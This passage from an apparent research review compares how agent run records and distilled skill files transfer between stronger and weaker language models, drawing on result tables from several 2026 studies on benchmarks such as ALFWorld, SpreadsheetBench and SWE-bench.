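Matching each run to its instruction added 0.8 points, while retrieving relevant examples rather than random ones added 4.2. Shuffled examples still did better than no examples, as one would expect if the runs help partly by showing valid actions. The shuffle is mild because the retrieved instructions all resemble the test question, and so resemble each other. The differences are also small enough that a repeat could change how the middle two rows rank against the top and bottom rows.

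Counts of invalid actions support the same explanation more clearly. On a date-picking task, PaLM-2 averaged 1.3 invalid actions without examples and 0.1 with them. On ToolQA, the average fell from 3.0 to 1.9. The examples showed PaLM-2 which actions its environment would accept, and it could learn this by exploring, without a stronger model's help.

The examples had gaps in coverage here too, and this time people found them. Every flight that PaLM-2 booked in its examples was in December, while the test used dates throughout the year. On a search task, its examples showed how to open a given page of results, but the test required finding a result by its number, such as the ninth, which involves counting the results on each page. Some runs also didn't carry out their instructions, and removing those examples raised the score on the web tasks by another 7 points.

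### Unfamiliar tasks and very small targets

Raw runs transfer poorly to tasks of a different kind. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini read its own runs from other coding benchmarks. The runs included failed attempts, and they recorded commands and results but not the reasoning. Average success over six benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 53.4%, about five more tasks out of 491. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, success fell from 31.5% to 27.0%. In one case, the agent closely followed a stored run containing a command that had caused an error, and it also ended in an error. Short general lessons drawn from the same runs raised the six-benchmark average to 56.0%.

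Very small target models may not be able to use retrieved runs at all. In *Empowering GUI Agents via Autonomous Experience Exploration and Hindsight Experience Utilization* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model operating graphical interfaces completed 7.8% of tasks without stored experience and 3.7% with it. A 3-billion-parameter model completed none with it. Training on the same experience raised their completion rates to 19.9% and 11.1%, so the experience was useful, but these models couldn't use it from the prompt.

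No 2026 study seems to have repeated the Sonnet experiment with a newer pair of models and the target's own runs as a control. Most recent systems that share experience between models first turn the runs into written rules, including *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), *SwarmBench* (2026) and *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026).

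## Cross-model tests of written procedures distilled from runs

A skill file condenses many recorded runs into about a page of instructions, which an agent can receive with every task. Skill files usually contain no demonstrations, but this report covers them because their advice comes from runs that could have served as demonstrations. The largest recent tables of results for several generators paired with several targets also come from tests of skill files.

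### From runs to a page of instructions

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, use a deliberately simple method:

1. An agent attempts practice tasks, and the system stores each run with its outcome.
2. A model called the extractor reads one run at a time and notes up to three patterns: good strategies if the run succeeded, mistakes if it failed.
3. The extractor merges these notes in groups of ten, combining duplicates and dropping vague ones, until one set remains.
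4. It turns that set into a file of at most 3,000 characters, which goes into the target's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task.

A short invented file for household tasks might look like this.

```
name: household-tasks
description: For finding objects, changing them and putting them somewhere.

- Try the likely places first, then every other shelf and container.
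- Open closed containers. You can't see inside them from outside.
- To heat something, pick it up, take it to the microwave, then heat it.
- Avoid: bringing a cup when the task asks for a mug.
```

More elaborate systems revise the file over many rounds. After each edit, an agent attempts a separate set of practice tasks, and the edit stays only if the score rises.

When the examples are raw demonstrations, the model that solves the practice tasks normally also writes them. For skill files, one model can make the runs and another can write the file, and either model's score can be used to decide which edits to keep. Studies that seem to disagree about stronger generators often gave the stronger model different jobs.

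### Five extractors working from the target's own runs

In the main experiment by Huang and colleagues, the runs always come from the target. The extractor only summarises them, so even a strong extractor can't show the target how it would have solved the tasks. The researchers tested six targets in five domains: household tasks, spreadsheets, software repair, web search and tool calls. All of these models also served as extractors except the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, which couldn't follow the extraction instructions reliably.

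The file lowered the target's score in 25% of the 150 combinations. This negative transfer occurred in 47% of combinations on ALFWorld, the simulated household, but in only 13% on both SpreadsheetBench and SWE-bench Verified, the software test. Many of the changes were small. Each score is an average of three runs, but ALFWorld has only 134 test tasks, so a change of 1.5 points is about two tasks.

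The table shows how many points each extractor's files added, averaged over the six targets.

| Extractor | ALFWorld | SpreadsheetBench | SWE-bench Verified | SEAL-0 (web search) | BFCL-v4 (tool calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.66 | +1.67 | +2.45 | +3.77 | +3.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.62 | +3.22 | +2.51 | +4.85 | +4.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.62 | +4.11 | +1.62 | −0.12 | +1.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.42 | +5.86 | +3.11 | +2.95 | +3.38 |
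| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.50 | +3.33 | +0.91 | +0.08 | +1.84 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the six models at spreadsheet tasks without a file, but the files it wrote for those tasks helped least. Flash-Lite solved only 25% of the tasks itself, yet its files helped most. GPT-5.4-mini's files were also at least slightly more useful than GPT-5.4's in every domain. Weaker models did not always write better files, though. Qwen3.5-35B was weaker than Flash-Lite on spreadsheets, and its files helped least on average across the five domains.

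The next table uses the same runs to compare how much the two smaller commercial models gained from a file written by the larger model in their family and from a file they wrote themselves. This is the most important comparison for judging a stronger generator.

| Domain | GPT-5.4-mini, file by GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini, own file | Flash-Lite, file by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flash-Lite, own file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
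| ALFWorld | +1.00 | +4.23 | +1.49 | −2.49 |
| SpreadsheetBench | +0.34 | +2.50 | +1.50 | +6.17 |
| SWE-bench Verified | +3.20 | +3.20 | +2.93 | +3.47 |
| SEAL-0 | −1.49 | +3.23 | +2.99 | −1.24 |
| BFCL-v4 | +3.92 | +6.16 | +4.20 | +8.12 |

The file the target model wrote itself did better in seven of the ten comparisons and tied in one, so a stronger model's summary of the target's runs was no better, on average, than the target's own.

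Two files tested with GPT-5.4 on SpreadsheetBench suggest a reason. Flash-Lite's file raised GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points, while GPT-5.4's own file raised it by 4.3. Flash-Lite's file included a warning that when a script writes a formula into a cell, nothing calculates the result, so the agent should calculate the value in Python and write that instead. GPT-5.4's file included sensible advice to establish what the task requires before coding and to keep edits small, but following it doesn't prevent the formula error.

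The extraction prompt may have contributed to this. Its instructions were to describe high-level patterns and leave out error messages and the names of specific commands. A model that followed these instructions more closely would have written vaguer advice.

### Files that read well but don't help

A file's usefulness is hard to judge by reading it. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 151 pairs of files, each pair written for the same target and domain, and asked which file would produce better results. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. When the two files differed by at least 5 points in their effect, it chose correctly only 15.8% of the time.

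The researchers then had GPT-5.4 compare good and bad files and list the differences. Three features predicted usefulness: explaining why agents fail, giving specific steps, and forbidding particular harmful actions. With these criteria, the judge's accuracy rose to 73.8%. That figure is probably too high, because the criteria came from the same collection of files.

The researchers got better evidence by adding the criteria to the extractor's instructions. This improved the files for all nine combinations of target and domain they tried, by 1.55 points on average. Asking instead for general qualities such as clarity and completeness lowered the average by 0.59 points.

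### One file for every target

In the main experiment, each target model received advice based on its own runs, so the results can't show whether a stronger model's runs help. In a separate test, GPT-5.4-mini wrote one file of spreadsheet advice from GPT-5.4's runs and another from Qwen3.5-9B's runs, and all six targets used both files.

The file based on GPT-5.4's runs raised every target's score, by between 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. In the main experiment, where GPT-5.4-mini summarised each target's own runs, Gemini lost 2.7 points and Qwen gained 5.5. Both therefore did better with advice from GPT-5.4's runs than from their own, although GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the files.

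The file based on Qwen3.5-9B's runs lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. Qwen3.5-9B solves only about 14% of spreadsheet tasks, so most of its runs were probably failures. The researchers found elsewhere that files based only on failed runs did worst. A stronger model may therefore help more by solving the practice tasks than by summarising the results. However, the test used only one file from each set of runs, and another file extracted from the same runs could have been better or worse.

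Target models also differ in how well they can apply the same kind of advice. With skill files, GPT-5.4 more often calculated values in Python, which it could already do, instead of writing formulas. Qwen3.5-9B switched from rewriting whole tables to editing the workbook in place. This preserved the workbook's structure but required more complicated code, and the model made more mistakes.

### Four studies that seem to disagree

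Four other studies moved files from one model to another. *SkillMentor* (Bao, Xie et al., 2026) found that a weak model gained less from a stronger model's files than from its own. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian et al., 2026) found several cases where a weak model gained more from the stronger model's files. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) reports that files made for GPT-5.4 also improved its smaller versions. *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (PASE; Wang, Xiong et al., 2026) concludes that stronger models write files that transfer better.

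The table gives scores in percent. "Own file" means a file made from the target's own runs or mistakes, regardless of which model wrote the file. LiveMath is a set of multiple-choice questions about mathematical research.

| Study | Target | Test | No file | Own file | Stronger model's file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | AppWorld | 24.4 | 35.1 | 31.3 (Qwen3.5-9B) |
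| Bao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | BFCL-v3 | 40.2 | 59.6 | 48.3 (Qwen3.5-9B) |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 34.7 | 63.4 | 70.2 (Qwen3.6-27B) |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | SpreadsheetBench | 24.3 | 33.6 | 50.5 (Qwen3.6-27B) |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 36.1 | 47.5 | 45.5 (GPT-5.4) |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4-nano | SpreadsheetBench | 23.5 | 42.5 | 26.5 (GPT-5.4) |
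| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | LiveMath | 14.7 | 32.8 | 19.2 (GPT-5.4) |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4-nano | LiveMath | 23.2 | 27.2 | 28.8 (GPT-5.4) |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Table tasks, average | 32.0 | 62.8 | 64.1 (Qwen3.7-Plus) |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | Table tasks, average | 48.9 | 59.1 | 60.6 (Qwen3.7-Plus) |

Every file in the table beat having no file. The studies' results conflict on whether a stronger model's file beats the target model's own, and the studies also differ in what the stronger model did.

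| Experiment | Who made the runs | Who wrote the file | Whose score decided what to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillMentor | The stronger model | A 4B model trained for the job | The stronger model's |
| SkillOpt | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4's |
| WikiSkill | The stronger model | The stronger model | The stronger model's |
| PASE | The stronger model | The stronger model | The stronger model's |

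In SkillMentor, a small model called the mentor invents tasks and looks for those that a strong reference model handles much better than the model it is helping. It then writes a file to correct the failure, and the system keeps the file only if it raises the helped model's score on that task. A stronger model's files are therefore the ones written to correct its own mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B needed 29 files on AppWorld and Qwen3.5-4B needed 42, so the 9B model's files lack corrections for mistakes that only the 4B model makes. In the other direction, files made for a 0.6-billion-parameter model worked as well for the 9B model as its own.

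SkillOpt also uses a strong model, GPT-5.5, to write the files in both columns, including the target's "own" files. The columns therefore differ in which model's runs GPT-5.5 learned from and which model's scores were used to approve its edits. The target's own runs gave better results in three of the four cases, and the stronger model's runs were better by only 1.6 points in the fourth.

WikiSkill and PASE change the model for every job at once, so they can't show which job benefits from a stronger model. In WikiSkill, Qwen3.5-9B scored 70.2% on ALFWorld with a file from the 27B model and 69.2% with one from the 4B model. The result is therefore better evidence that the 9B model's own file was poor than that a stronger author helps.

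Model strength mattered more on spreadsheets, where the 4B model's file raised the 9B model's score only from 24.3% to 25.0%. The same file lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. Tang and colleagues found that the file contained workarounds for the small model's limits, such as single-line Python commands, which kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. It also called for extra checks that could use up Gemini's allowed steps.

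In PASE, Qwen3.7-Plus's files were the best on average for all three targets, but they beat the two other models' own files by only 1.3 and 1.5 points. It isn't clear that Qwen3.7-Plus was the strongest model, because Gemma-4-31B had a higher average without files, 48.9% to Qwen3.7-Plus's 45.2%.

PASE files can also include a program for the target to run. A target may be able to call a program it couldn't write, so a strong author's procedure should be easier to use in this form. In SkillMentor and SkillOpt, the target has to carry out the written instructions itself.

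### When a stronger author helps

Two of these studies also varied which model wrote the procedure while keeping the target model fixed. In SkillOpt, GPT-5.5 and the target each wrote a file from the target's runs, and the target's score determined which edits were kept. The table shows the points gained over using no file.

| Test | Target | File by GPT-5.5 | File by the target | Share of the gain from the target's own file |
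|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-mini | +11.4 | +7.1 | 62% |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-nano | +19.0 | +11.9 | 63% |
| SearchQA | GPT-5.4-mini | +4.3 | +2.4 | 56% |
| SearchQA | GPT-5.4-nano | +19.0 | +14.1 | 74% |

Bao and colleagues likewise tried several mentors without special training. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5-4B scored 29.5% with another copy of itself as the mentor, 31.8% with Qwen3.6-Flash and 33.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Training the 4B mentor to write corrections raised the score to 35.1%, a larger gain than either stronger mentor gave.

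Using a stronger model to write the files helped in both of these experiments but not in the one by Huang and colleagues, although all three based the files on the target's own behaviour. The most likely reason is that SkillOpt tests the many edits its writing model proposes, and only one to four survived in the final files that the researchers examined. Huang and colleagues used the first file the extractor produced. A strong model may have more good ideas but be unable to tell which will help a weaker one, as the failure of the GPT-5.4 judge suggests. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving strong and weak models the same runs, with and without testing the resulting files on the target.

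Other 2026 studies mostly found that files work better when fitted to the model that uses them. In *SkillRevise* (2026), files made with GPT-5.5 helped four other models on 57 tasks, but files revised for each model helped all four more. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 16 tasks without a file, 33 with GPT-5.5's files and 41 with its own. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 6, 11 and 26. GPT-5.5 had solved all of these tasks itself, which if anything should have favoured its files. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) reports the same pattern for files exchanged between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other model's files improved 11 of 12 results, but each model did better on average with its own.

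*Skill Transfer* (2026) repairs a strong agent's file for use by a weak one. The method compares the two agents' runs and adds instructions for any steps the weak agent leaves out. The repaired files worked better than the originals across four weak agents, but they helped much less when the weak agent was unable to carry out a step.

Runs from several models may work better than runs from any one model. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), files based on several models' runs led to 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for files based on a single model's runs. Weaker models' runs were more useful than stronger models', which agrees with SkillMentor but not with the spreadsheet test in which Qwen3.5-9B's runs produced a poor file. Failures are useful if they reveal mistakes that other models also make, but a file needs some successful runs to show what to do instead.

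### Rules about the test

Some of the largest gains are unlikely to come from new ability. In WikiSkill, a file written by the 4B model raised Gemma-4-31B's score on LiveMath from 33.9% to 73.1%, compared with 56.7% when Gemma used its own file. Gemma is nearly eight times the size of the 4B model, so the file probably didn't add that much mathematical knowledge.

A file that SkillOpt produced for the same benchmark suggests a possible explanation. It includes a rule for questions that ask for the strongest true statement, which is to choose the strongest justifiable option over true but weaker ones. This rule concerns how to read the questions, and any model that can do the mathematics can apply it immediately. The spreadsheet rule about writing values instead of formulas is also tied to the test, which checks the values in the cells. Such rules are valuable where the real work has the same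 conventions, but they may be useless elsewhere.

The share of the gap that the weaker model recovers depends on whether the stronger model is also scored with a file. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B scored 34.7% without a file and 70.2% with Qwen3.6-27B's file. The 27B model scored 52.8% without a file, so by that measure the smaller model recovered 196% of the gap. With the same kind of file, the 27B model scored 77.6%, which lowers the recovered share to 83%. The second comparison is fairer because both models benefit from the practice runs.

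### Human authors and larger models

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared procedure files written by humans with files the agents wrote themselves, using 84 tasks in areas from software to healthcare. Human-written files raised the average success rate of seven agents from 24.3% to 40.6%. Self-written files lowered the average by 1.3 points for the five agents that could use them. The researchers concluded that models can't reliably write the procedures they benefit from reading.

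That conclusion was too broad. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the models wrote these files after seeing the task and used them immediately. They had no practice runs to learn from, so the files could contain only what the models already knew. *Skill∞* (2026) instead improves files automatically over repeated attempts. On SkillsBench, its files gave a 60.7% success rate, compared with 56.4% for human-written files, 45.5% for no file and 42.9% for files written without practice.

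*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models write better files. Six models wrote files for 20 tasks using four methods, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used every file. The table shows Sonnet's success rate, averaged over the four methods.

| Family | Small author | Medium author | Large author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 26.9 (Haiku 4.5) | 31.1 (Sonnet 4.6) | 31.0 (Opus 4.6) |
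| Gemini | 22.0 (3.1 Flash Lite) | 31.7 (3 Flash) | 31.7 (3.1 Pro) |

In each family, files written by the smallest model gave the worst results, but the largest model's files did no better than the medium one's. Sonnet was also the target model, so Opus's files helped it no more than its own did. The rankings varied by method, and each average combines results that differ by up to 20 points.

Sonnet solved 10.2% of the tasks without a file and 74.5% with human-written files. Part of that difference arises because the researchers chose only tasks that an agent failed at least half the time without a file and that they had seen it solve with the human-written one.

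Repeated revision helped only when it brought in new information. When Sonnet revised its own files for office tasks over four rounds, its success rate rose briefly and then fell sharply. The rate kept rising when Sonnet could ask questions of a teacher model with access to the human-written files.

### What carries over to raw demonstrations

Demonstrations, like procedure files, probably can't be judged reliably by reading them, so the only sure test is to try them on the target model. If the target can't carry out a step written as a rule, it probably can't carry out the same step shown in a recorded run either.

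The results about extractors are less relevant, because a stronger model's recorded runs show the target how that model acts, down to the exact commands. Huang and colleagues prompted their extractor to leave such details out. This may be one reason their files added at most 7.5 points on ALFWorld, while Sonnet's recorded runs raised GPT-4.1-mini from 18% to 87%. The comparison is loose, because the targets given the files started at 36% to 88% and so apparently could already use the commands.

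Wording may matter less in a skill file than in a worked example. Rewriting one file as a numbered list, a checklist or plain paragraphs made no detectable difference to any target model. But the rewrites changed the layout more than the vocabulary, so they don't test whether targets learn best from explanations in familiar words. Short files should also avoid much of the harm that long reasoning traces do by filling the prompt.

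Distillation may also change how errors carry over. An extractor that merges notes from many runs will tend to drop a mistake that occurs only once, but it can turn a repeated mistake into an explicit rule and leave out the environment's responses that might have exposed it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the task was to look up month names in a table. One text-only file included a fallback rule to work out the name from the month's number if the lookup failed. An agent that follows this rule could write "September" where the table has "SEP". None of these studies planted false rules in skill files to measure how often a target follows them.
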